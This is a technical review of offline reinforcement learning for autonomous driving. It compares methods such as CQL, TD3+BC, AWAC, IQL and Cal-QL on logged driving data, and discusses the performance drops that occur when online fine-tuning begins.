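Professional drivers and well-tested software seldom crash, so logs contain almost no crashes, and apparent crashes are often errors. When Fu and colleagues replayed the recording car exactly as it had driven, Waymax registered a collision in 0.61% of scenes and a road departure in 0.32%. They attributed these to noise in the bounding boxes and the logged data. A reward formula that checks for overlapping boxes would count these collisions as real, so the critic's few examples of crashing could be mostly false. In Argoverse 2, researchers also have to guess each vehicle's size before checking for overlap.

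Near-misses are scarce for the same reason. Both datasets include a high share of difficult interactions, but the drivers handle them well. The log of a tight merge contains only the gap the driver chose.

Simulation can supply examples of bad driving. Besides their highway recordings, Lee and colleagues provide datasets collected by simulated policies at different stages of training: random, half-trained, fully trained and mixtures of these. The random policy tries many actions that no human driver would. But its mistakes happen in simulated traffic, so the critic learns from them how simulated drivers, rather than real ones, respond to a bad lane change.

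### Choosing which scenes to train on

Even in hand-picked scenes, most steps are routine. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) tests whether offline training improves when it samples difficult examples more often. All the agents use conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data. They train on more than 100,000 Waymo scenes, then drive in Waymax on 1,000 unseen ones.

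The study compares three measures of difficulty. A hand-written score combines sudden changes in acceleration or turning, distance from the lane centre and three smaller terms. Model disagreement is high where five cloned policies, each trained on a different 80% of the data, predict different actions. Action rarity is high when the recorded driver did something unusual, such as braking hard. Each measure can weight single steps or whole scenes.

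| How training examples are drawn | Collisions | Off road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| Uniformly, with an added cloning loss | 14.0% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Hand-written score, by step | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Hand-written score, by scene | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% |
| Model disagreement, by step | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Model disagreement, by scene | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
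| Action rarity, by step | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| Action rarity, by scene | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% |

All six schemes beat uniform sampling. The weighted agents also use the cloning loss, so 14.0% is a fairer baseline for collisions than the 16.0% in the paper's headline comparison. The drop from 14.0% to 5.5% is far larger than chance would produce over 1,000 scenes, but the difference between 5.5% and 6.5% could be chance. Guillen-Perez also concludes that weighting whole scenes improves long-range planning. Weighting them by the hand-written score raised average progress from 27.5 to 40.7 m, but weighting them by model disagreement lowered it slightly, from 30.2 to 28.9 m.

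The size of the gain is doubtful, partly because the main text and the appendix differ on whether training ran for a million steps or 510,000, and on whether the cloning loss fades out or grows. The uniform baseline also looks weak. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, a CQL agent trained without any of these schemes collided in 4.1% of 1,000 unseen Waymo scenes, a lower rate than the best weighted agent here, although it succeeded in only 54.4%. The two studies differ in inputs, rewards and discount factor, so their results are not directly comparable, but better tuning of the baseline might have removed part of the gap.

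Measurement noise can also distort the hand-written score, which treats a jerk (change in acceleration per second) of 8 m/s³ as extreme. Independent errors of 5 cm/s in the recorded speeds would produce jerk errors of about 12 m/s³, so the score may pick out some badly tracked steps as well as hard manoeuvres.

Selecting whole scenes can also bias the critic by changing how often outcomes appear in its training data. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of 100 scenes that start from the same state, and training draws that scene ten times as often as each of the others. Hard braking then makes up about 9% of the critic's examples from that state instead of 1%, and the critic may underestimate the value of following another car. Waymo's and Argo's own searches for interesting scenes have the same effect before researchers receive the data.

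### Using the logs as simulator scenes

The same files can also start a simulation. Waymax takes its opening scene, with up to 128 road users, from a log and then lets the policy drive. ScenarioNet's *Argoverse 2.0* guide describes how to convert Argoverse logs into a database of scenes.

The simplest way to move the other road users is log replay, which repeats their recorded movements. It needs no model of human behaviour because the movements come from real traffic, but they become less believable as the policy's car drifts from where the recorded car was.

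Waymax also includes reactive traffic based on the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car. In its usual form, a driver at speed v, with a gap s to the car ahead and a closing speed Δv, accelerates at

$$a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^{*}}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^{*}=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

where v₀ is the preferred speed, s₀ the minimum gap, T the preferred time gap and b a comfortable rate of braking. The simulated cars keep to their recorded paths and use the formula only to set their speed.

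Suppose the policy has slowed to 6 m/s where the human driver kept going at 10 m/s, and a car 20 m behind is moving at 10 m/s. With typical settings (v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a_max = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s²), a reactive follower brakes at about 1.6 m/s². Under log replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the policy's car five seconds later.

Fu and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-learning, a method that learns only a critic and picks the action it rates highest, against each kind of traffic. They then tested every agent against both:

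| Traffic in training | Collisions under log replay | Collisions in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| Reactive | 25.15% | 6.50% |

Both agents collided less in reactive traffic, partly because the cars behind them could brake. But the agent trained in reactive traffic did nearly three times worse under log replay than the agent trained on log replay. Fu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit drivers who always stop for it, and so had little reason to avoid collisions itself.

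## How are the actor and the critic trained from logs alone?

Behaviour cloning trains the actor to copy the recorded actions, but it produces no critic. Training a critic from logs is harder, because ordinary Q-learning relies on value estimates for actions that no recorded driver took. The main offline methods lower those estimates, keep the actor close to the recorded actions, or avoid using such estimates.

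### Behaviour cloning

Cloning adjusts the actor's weights θ to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_{\theta}(a|s)\right]$$

If the actor outputs a bell curve of fixed width around one action, this amounts to minimising the squared distance between that action and the driver's. Squared error works badly where drivers split between two good choices. Suppose, 20 m behind the slower car in the running example, half the drivers brake gently and the other half steer left to overtake. The action with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which drives the car along the lane line. An actor that can represent separate choices, for instance by scoring a fixed list of manoeuvres, avoids this averaging.

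The cloned actor drives reasonably in situations that resemble the logs, but its small errors compound once it drives by itself. The cloning loss contains no rewards or next states, so cloning doesn't produce a critic, and changing the rewards in the dataset wouldn't change the actor.

It is easy to add a critic for the recorded drivers. The critic update in the first section takes the next action a′ from the actor. If it takes the driver's actual next action instead, every action in the update comes from the log:

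$$\Big(r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a'_{\text{log}})-Q_{\phi}(s,a)\Big)^{2}$$

This critic estimates what follows an action if the recorded drivers stay in control. It can rank logged actions, but it undervalues good ones that the drivers followed with mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reports that policies built on such a critic do well on simple simulated walking tasks and very poorly on mazes, where a good route has to combine parts of several recorded ones. To combine them, the critic must assume that good actions will be followed by more good actions.

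### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on logs

Q-learning makes that assumption by using the best available next action in its target:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every possible action, including those that no driver took in that situation. For these out-of-distribution actions, the critic extrapolates from other actions and states. Some of its estimates are too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

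Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimates are off by random errors of about 0.1 (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.15. That inflated value enters the target for the previous state, where another maximum adds a further 0.15, and so on back through the drive. If nothing corrects the errors and γ = 0.99, the inflation settles at about

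$$\frac{0.99\times0.154}{1-0.99}\approx 15$$

In the running example the best possible return is 0, so an estimate of 15 is absurd.

Replacing the maximum with an actor doesn't prevent overestimation. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it drifts towards the overestimated ones and then supplies them as a′ in the next target. The policy doesn't drive during offline training, so no crash can correct these estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that only the actions can be unfamiliar during offline training, because every state in the update comes from the data. Unfamiliar states appear later, when the policy drives.

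Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, tested this on a simulated running robot with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories. Soft actor-critic learned about as slowly with this data in its buffer as from scratch.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's loss. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use most widely, the critic minimises

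$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^{2}\Big]$$

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher value than the actions in the log. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty relative to the usual error term.

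Take a state with two possible actions, where the critic gives the logged one a value of 5 and the unlogged one a value of 7. The penalty, before multiplying by α, is

$$\log\left(e^{5}+e^{7}\right)-5\approx 7.13-5=2.13$$

Its gradient with respect to the unlogged value is the unlogged action's share of the exponentials, e⁷/(e⁵+e⁷) ≈ 0.88. For the logged value it is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88. Each gradient descent step therefore lowers the unlogged value and raises the logged value by equal amounts. The gradients shrink as the logged value overtakes the unlogged one, and are only ±0.12 once it leads by 2.

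The error term pulls logged values back towards their targets, and the two forces balance at

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a|s)}{\pi_{\beta}(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where p is the action's share of the exponentials and π_β is its share of the logged actions. Suppose 90% of drivers brake at a certain gap and 10% hold their speed, with targets of 0 for braking and −0.28 for holding speed. With α = 1, braking settles at about +0.11 and holding speed at −1.28. The penalty has widened a gap of 0.28 to almost 1.4, so the actor will strongly prefer the common action.

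The estimate for braking ends up slightly above its true value, even though the method is conservative. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the policy's average value too low, but not that it makes the value of every action too low. In the example, the average for a policy that brakes 80% of the time shifts by 0.8 × 0.11 − 0.2 × 1 ≈ −0.11. A simpler version without the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but the bound is looser.

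Driving has continuous actions, so the sum becomes an integral, which implementations estimate from samples. Guillen-Perez samples ten actions per state and sets α = 10.

A critic trained this way can undervalue good actions that are missing from the logs. These low values can contribute to a drop in performance when online training begins, which a later variant, Cal-QL, aims to prevent.

### Adding a cloning term to the actor: TD3+BC

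Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the critic's loss alone and change the actor's. They start from TD3, an off-policy algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and make the actor maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^{2}\right],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{mean of }|Q|}$$

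The first term rewards actions with high values, and the second, the cloning term, penalises distance from the recorded action. Dividing by the mean of |Q| keeps the two in balance, because larger rewards would otherwise outweigh the cloning term.

For example, scaling accelerations from −10 to 8 m/s² onto the range from −1 to 1 makes one unit equal to 9 m/s². A mean |Q| of 5 gives λ = 0.5. If the critic's value rises by 0.4 per unit of acceleration, the actor's loss is lowest 0.1 units, or 0.9 m/s², above the recorded action. If a critic error made that slope ten times steeper, the actor would move a full unit, or 9 m/s². The cloning term therefore limits the effect of critic errors but doesn't eliminate it.

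On 15 datasets of simulated walking and running, TD3+BC scored 979 in total, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took over four hours. CQL's lower score may be partly due to its published code, which scores lower than Kumar and colleagues reported. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as a de facto standard baseline.

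Fujimoto and Gu also found that with every offline method they tested, including their own, a policy with a good average score could still do very badly in single episodes, and its score depended on exactly when training stopped. Both problems were much smaller when TD3 was trained online. Two checkpoints from the same offline run may therefore be quite different starting points for a warm start.

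### Weighted cloning: AWAC

Nair and colleagues designed advantage weighted actor-critic (AWAC) for offline training followed by online training. Its actor maximises a cloning objective in which better actions count for more:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_{\theta}(a|s)\;e^{\beta A(s,a)}\right],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose that at the 20 m gap, half the drivers in the logs brake in time, which has a value of 0, and half brake too late, which has a value of −0.6. If the actor so far copies both groups equally, V is −0.3 and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. With β = 3, the weights are about 2.5 and 0.4, so the actor copies the early brakers six times as strongly as the late ones. With β = 0, every action has a weight of 1 and the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

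The actor copies only logged actions. Earlier methods achieved a similar effect by training a separate model of the recorded behaviour and keeping the actor close to it, but Nair and colleagues found that such models fit poorly once online data arrived. AWAC still uses values for actions that the logs may lack, because it computes V(s) by averaging Q over the actor's own actions and uses one of those actions in the critic's target. An actor fitted to recorded actions can also produce actions that lie between them, and AWAC relies on these being close enough to the data for the critic's estimates to be accurate.

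### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes that dependence. Kostrikov and colleagues train a state-value critic V alongside the Q critic, and both losses use recorded actions only:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^{2}\right],\quad u=Q_{\bar\phi}(s,a)-V(s)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q_{\phi}(s,a)\big)^{2}\right]$$

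The symbol 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 the first loss is a squared error, and V(s) becomes the average value of the logged actions. With τ = 0.9, an action whose value is above V counts nine times as much as one whose value is below it, so V moves up towards the value of the best logged action. For the two kinds of driver above, V is −0.3 at τ = 0.5, −0.18 at τ = 0.7 and −0.06 at τ = 0.9. It approaches 0, the value of braking in time, as τ approaches 1. The critic estimates the result of choosing well among the recorded actions without evaluating any others.

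IQL uses two separate losses because a lopsided loss applied directly to outcomes would favour luck as well as good decisions. For example, a driver who squeezes into a tiny gap may get away with it because the car behind happened to brake. IQL therefore uses the lopsided loss only to compare actions, and the ordinary squared error in the second loss averages over what other road users did.

The actor learns by the same weighted cloning as in AWAC. It does not affect the critics, so it can train after them or alongside them.

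*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still builds on IQL and gives 0.7 as the typical τ. However, IQL is sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports five alternative choices that each cut IQL's total score by 14 to 17%, including a higher τ and unnormalised rewards.

### Rewards have to separate good driving from bad

These methods improve on cloning only if the reward distinguishes between the logged actions. The example with late brakers assumed that some recorded drivers crash, which is rare in real logs. If the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a log without crashes contains only zero rewards. A Q value of 0 for every action then fits the data perfectly, and every advantage is 0. AWAC and IQL therefore reduce to cloning, and the Q term in TD3+BC adds nothing useful to the cloning term. CQL still lowers the Q values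 of unlogged actions, so its actor prefers the logged ones and also imitates the drivers.

Researchers can fix this with a reward that changes before anything goes wrong, such as Guillen-Perez's penalty for a short time to collision, or with data that include failures.

### Results on recorded human driving

Guillen-Perez compared cloning with CQL on about 200,000 Waymo scenes. The cloned actors used three different networks. The simplest took the scene as one flat list of numbers, the second encoded each road user and map point separately, and the third added a transformer to relate them. CQL used the transformer for both actor and critic. Each policy then drove in Waymax on 1,000 unseen scenes.

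| Policy | Success | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, flat list | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, separate encoders | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

CQL succeeded three times as often as the best clone and collided about an eighth as often. Guillen-Perez concludes that offline reinforcement learning is critical for driving over long horizons, but the clones look weak. The behaviour-cloned baseline in the GIGAFLOW paper collided in 4.59% of scenes in Waymax, close to the CQL figure. The inputs and test scenes differ, so this is only a rough check, but a better clone might have closed much of the gap. Guillen-Perez also notes that the transformer clone overfitted its training data.

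The CQL agent reached its goal in only 53.2% of scenes. In about four scenes out of ten, it stayed on the road and did not crash but failed to reach its goal.

AD4RL, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, covers more methods on simpler roads. Each policy was trained on one dataset and then drove in simulated traffic. The table gives average returns over five training runs on some of the datasets. DDPG+BC is similar to TD3+BC. BCQ trains a model to propose actions like those in the data, and the critic picks the best one.

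| Training data | Cloning | DDPG+BC | BCQ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, US Highway 101 | 1,202 | 1,447 | 1,502 | 1,261 | 1,262 |
| Fully trained policy, highway | 1,566 | 822 | 1,563 | 1,473 | 1,538 |
| Half-trained policy, lane reduction | 311 | 303 | 1,260 | 344 | 1,319 |
| Random policy, highway | 622 | −2 | 884 | −10 | 434 |

On the human data, CQL and IQL beat cloning by about 5%, far less than the variation between runs. BCQ beat cloning by 25%, but their ranges of two standard deviations overlap slightly. On the highway data from a fully trained policy, cloning did as well as any other method, probably because there was little left to improve. In the lane-reduction task, data from a fully trained policy gave returns of 1,267 for BCQ and 1,248 for IQL, compared with 968 for cloning. BCQ and IQL gained most over cloning in that task with data from a half-trained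 policy, which contains both better and worse decisions to choose between.

IQL's average beat cloning on 13 of the 19 datasets, and CQL's on only seven. Kumar and colleagues had reported that CQL earned two to five times the return of earlier methods on many tasks and was the only method to beat cloning on several sets of human demonstrations. That advantage did not carry over to highway driving. Poorly chosen settings may be part of the reason, as Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL's results on walking robots fell sharply without several small adjustments, including training the actor by cloning at first.

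### Adding failures from a simulator

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) take the second route and deliberately collect bad driving to train a policy that uses only camera images. They ran imitation-trained policies with added noise in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives, and stored the results, including collisions. Training then used this fixed dataset without further simulation, so the learning is strictly offline, although the data are not human logs.

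This creates a difficulty for the cloning term, which would now copy the crashes too. Noguchi and Yamamoto therefore clone a "pseudo-expert". For each simulated position, they find the two nearest points on the human driver's recorded path, interpolate between the human trajectories that start there, and choose the closest match from a list of 4,096 standard trajectories. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\log\pi_{\theta}(a|s)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_{\theta}(a_E|s)\right]$$

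where a is a trajectory drawn from the actor, a_E is the pseudo-expert's trajectory, and both averages run over the states in the dataset. They tested the policies on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, in which another vehicle cuts in, approaches head-on or blocks the lane.

| Training | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
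| Pseudo-expert cloning only | 31.8% | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, cloning the noisy policies | 16.0% | 69.3% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL, cloning the pseudo-expert | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the data | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |

Without a cloning term (α = 0), the policy collided in 87.3% of the dangerous scenes and completed only 21.6% of the ordinary routes. Unconstrained value learning thus fails in driving too. Too much cloning also hurt, and at α = 1 the policy collided in 48.8% of the dangerous scenes.

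The choice of data mattered as much as the algorithm. Adding random driving produced a policy that made good progress on ordinary roads but hit most of the sudden hazards. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that the critic learns to favour going straight, even where the car should stop, because it looks much better than random swerving. They compared six data mixtures on the same test scenes and used the best one for the main model, so its lead probably includes some luck. The main model still collides in half of the ordinary scenes.

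### Actions that fit the surrounding traffic

An action can be common in the logs and still be wrong for the traffic at that moment. Driving straight through a junction is ordinary, but it is not ordinary while another car is crossing. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, measure this mismatch by asking how likely the other road users' recorded movements would be if the car had taken a different path:

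$$\Delta_I=\log\frac{p(\tau_{\text{others}}\mid s,\ \tau_{\text{logged}})}{p(\tau_{\text{others}}\mid s,\ \tau_{\text{candidate}})}$$

Here τ_others is what the others did, τ_logged is the path the car took, and τ_candidate is the path the policy proposes. If the others' behaviour has a probability of 0.2 given the logged path and 0.02 given the candidate, Δ_I is log 10, or about 2.3, and training penalises the candidate.

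Estimating these probabilities directly would be very hard, so Selim and colleagues train two classifiers to tell logged paths from the policy's own. One receives the car's path and the other road users' movements, and the other receives only the car's path. Subtracting the second score from the first removes the effect of how unusual the path itself is, leaving a measure of how well it fits the traffic. The method doesn't need to predict how others would respond, but as a result it probably discourages manoeuvres that depend on others changing their behaviour, such as a merge where someone has to make room.

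The actor is a diffusion model that produces a 3.2-second trajectory by removing noise in several steps. Its training starts with behaviour cloning and keeps a cloning term in the loss throughout. Five critics score each trajectory, and the actor maximises their average score minus one standard deviation, so it avoids trajectories that the critics score very differently. The data are 744,832 transitions from human driving in nuPlan, including 12,108 artificial recoveries that start from a shifted position and rejoin the recorded path after two seconds.

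The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average ten checkpoints. All three policies use the same network.

| nuPlan test set | Cloning | Plain offline RL | With interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, log replay | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Test14-Hard, log replay | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Test14-Hard, reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Test14-Random, log replay | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
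| Test14-Random, reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

Plain offline learning scores 0.3 to 1.9 points higher than cloning in reactive traffic, but lower in two of the three replay tests. The interaction penalty raises the gains in reactive traffic to between 1.9 and 4.7 points. Scores vary by one or two points between checkpoints, so the smaller differences are doubtful. On InterPlan, a harder set of interactive scenes, the method scores 62.7 overall against 61.8 for the best earlier planner, but 51.8 against 73.0 on steering around obstacles.

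Offline reinforcement learning therefore improves only modestly on a good clone, far less than the threefold gain in the Waymo comparison. It also trails training in large-scale simulation. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy scored 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic, nearly ten points above the best result here. Selim and colleagues name online fine-tuning as the next step.

### What each method leaves for online training

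| Method | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | yes | none |
| CQL | yes | Q, with low values for unlogged actions |
| TD3+BC | yes, one fixed action per state | two Q critics |
| AWAC | yes | Q |
| IQL | yes | two Q critics and a V critic |
| Noguchi and Yamamoto | yes, chooses among 4,096 trajectories | Q for each trajectory |
| Selim and colleagues | yes, a diffusion model | five Q critics for whole trajectories |

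The online algorithm determines which of these critics is useful. Soft actor-critic and TD3 can continue from a Q critic. PPO needs V, which only IQL supplies directly. Averaging a Q critic over the actor's own actions also gives V, as an exact sum if the actor chooses among 4,096 trajectories or by sampling if actions are continuous. V can also be trained on the logs by minimising (r + γV(s′) − V(s))², which involves no actions.

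These V critics estimate the value of different driving behaviour. The one trained directly on the logs estimates how well the recorded drivers do, which is a fair first guess for a faithful clone in familiar situations. IQL's V is close to the value of the best recorded behaviour, so it may be too optimistic for the actor trained with it. In PPO, ordinary steps would then score as worse than expected until the critic adjusts.

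A critic also depends on the reward, the discount factor and the definition of an action. Values learned with γ = 0.95 are on the wrong scale for online training with γ = 0.99, and a critic that evaluates 3.2-second trajectories cannot evaluate a single 0.1-second steering command. A cloned actor is easier to reuse because it depends on neither the reward nor the discount factor.

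## What happens to the pretrained networks when online training begins?

A pretrained policy often gets worse soon after online training begins, and sometimes falls to the level of an untrained one. Zhou and colleagues call the drop "unlearning" if the policy can recover, and "forgetting" if further training can hardly undo it. When they pretrained policies for a simulated kitchen robot with CQL and IQL, then continued training online without the pretraining data, success fell to nearly 0% and did not recover.

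Recovery time varies widely among the policies that do recover. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median over 24 runs was 12,000 online steps, and the slowest run took 38,000. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus, in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, report about 500,000 steps for simulated walking robots. At ten decisions a second, 12,000 steps are 20 minutes of driving and 500,000 are almost 14 hours. A fast simulator can produce either amount in seconds, so a temporary drop matters little there, while forgetting wastes the whole offline stage. Even 20 minutes of degraded driving would be dangerous on a real car.

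The experiments in this section use robot arms, walking robots, mazes and puzzles, nearly all of them in simulation. They show what can go wrong when online training begins and which remedies are worth trying, but because none involves driving, they don't show how large the effects would be for a car.

### How a cautious critic misleads the actor

When online training begins, the actor still has the weights from offline training, so it starts with its full offline skill. Any drop in performance comes from the online updates, which move the actor towards the actions the critic rates highest.

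Suppose the car is behind a slower one, and the logged action is to brake early. With a reward that includes progress and comfort, this action has a true value of 5, but a critic trained with CQL, which deliberately lowers its estimates, gives it 3. Braking late and hard, which does not appear in the logs, has a true value of 4, and the critic gives it 2. Both estimates are too low, but the critic still correctly ranks braking early higher, so the actor brakes early.

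Online training adds randomness to the actions, so at some point the car brakes late, avoids a crash and earns a return of 4. The critic raises its estimate for late braking from 2 towards 4. Once that estimate passes 3, late braking looks better and the actor switches to it, so the return falls from 5 to 4. The estimate for early braking is still too low, but the car now seldom brakes early, so there is little new data to correct it. The policy recovers only after random variation produces enough early braking to lift that estimate above 4.

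Any action truly worth between 3 and 5 could cause the same mistake, so a more pessimistic critic leaves room for more of them.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) reports this pattern in a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's estimates were far below the true returns when online training began, and then jumped. The policy lost its skill at the switch and regained it as the estimates reached the true range. Policies pretrained with TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC instead improved slowly on this task.

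### Cal-QL: a floor under the pessimism

Nakamoto and colleagues prevent the mistake by limiting how far the critic can underestimate. Their limit is V^μ(s), the value of a reference policy μ, for which they use the recorded behaviour itself. They call a critic calibrated if its average value for the actor's actions is at least that high in every state of the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\theta}(s,a)\right]\;\ge\;V^{\mu}(s)$$

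In the version of CQL they start from, the penalty is the average value of the actor's actions minus the average value of the logged actions. Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) changes the first part:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\big(Q_{\theta}(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q_{\theta}(s,a)\right]$$

The penalty pushes Q down as before where Q is above V^μ. Where Q is below V^μ, the maximum equals V^μ, which does not depend on the critic's weights, so the penalty no longer pushes Q down.

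Suppose the recorded drivers averaged 4.5 in the braking example, because some of them braked less smoothly than others. The estimates might then develop like this:

| Action | True value | CQL at the switch | CQL after trying late braking | Cal-QL at the switch | Cal-QL after trying late braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early (logged) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Brake late (not in the logs) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

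With Cal-QL, trying late braking lowers its estimate, and the actor keeps braking early. If the recorded drivers had averaged only 3.5, the floor would be 3.5, and the estimate for late braking could still exceed the one for early braking for a while. Calibration therefore keeps the policy from switching to something worse than the recorded driving, but the policy can still get worse than it was before online training. With neural networks, calibration holds only on average, not in every state.

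To estimate V^μ, Nakamoto and colleagues add up the discounted rewards that followed each recorded state. This works when the recording runs to the end of the task. A Waymo scene stops after nine seconds, so the floor would be too low if the sum missed later progress rewards, or too high if it missed later penalties. In a test on kitchen tasks, a neural network fitted to these sums worked about as well as the sums themselves.

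The floor also depends on the reward. If the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a log without crashes has a return of 0 at every step, the highest possible value. Cal-QL could then never push the value of a dangerous unlogged action below 0, and it would lose most of CQL's protection.

Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 simulated tasks involving mazes, kitchen chores and object handling. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over all the tasks.

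| Method | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| CQL offline, then soft actor-critic without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Soft actor-critic from scratch, with the old data in its buffer | – | 23 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. Its advantage was largest with narrow data. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, with data from 25 human demonstrations and attempts by a policy cloned from them, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a maze where a script always walked the robot from the same start to the same goal, CQL lost its skill when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL showed no drop. The two methods performed alike with varied data from the same kind of maze, because CQL's estimates were already above the floor. Logs of competent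 driving are also narrow because they show few bad choices, so calibration should matter more for them than for the varied data.

The paper also splits regret, the total return lost while the policy is still learning, into two parts:

$$\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\Big[V^{*}(s_0)-\max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a)\Big]+\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q^{k}(s_0,a)-V^{\pi^{k}}(s_0)\Big]$$

Here k counts rounds of online training, V* is the best achievable value, and πᵏ is the policy in round k. The first sum is large when the critic's values are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. Calibration limits the first sum and CQL's pessimism limits the second.

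### When the estimates are too high

A critic without pessimism causes a different kind of drop in performance. Wexler and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots, then kept the actor and discarded the critic. They collected 50,000 steps with the fixed actor, trained a new critic on those steps, and only then began to update the actor. Performance collapsed in most runs.

To find out why, they compared the new critic's value for the actor's own action with its values for random variations of it. The actor's action ranked in the 52nd percentile on average, so the critic gave higher values to about half of the untried variations. With the original critic, which had been trained on many good and bad actions while the policy learned, the actor's action ranked in the 95th percentile. An actor that follows the new critic therefore changes in an almost arbitrary direction and soon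 reaches states on which neither network has been trained, which is why recovery takes so long.

Unfamiliar states are a problem even for cautious methods such as CQL, which lowers value estimates only in states that the dataset contains. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) describes how overestimates in other states can mislead the policy. For example, if no log shows a car on the hard shoulder, the critic may happen to give that state a high value. The first time the car drifts there, this value enters the target for the previous step, so drifting looks like a good decision. The car repeats it until enough bad outcomes have corrected the estimate.

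In simulated robot experiments, better pretrained policies also tended to lose more performance. On one robot, soft actor-critic did the most damage to the policies with the highest starting scores. On two others, every policy fell to a nearly random level before it recovered, so the best ones fell furthest. A good clone of human drivers may therefore need more protection during the switch to online training than a mediocre one.

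### Mixing old and new data

Training on the logged data alongside the new data keeps the critic's offline estimates from drifting. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Cal-QL on a kitchen task by making 0, 5, 10 or 25% of each batch logged data. The less logged data they used, the larger the critic's errors on the logged data became, while its errors on the new data stayed small.

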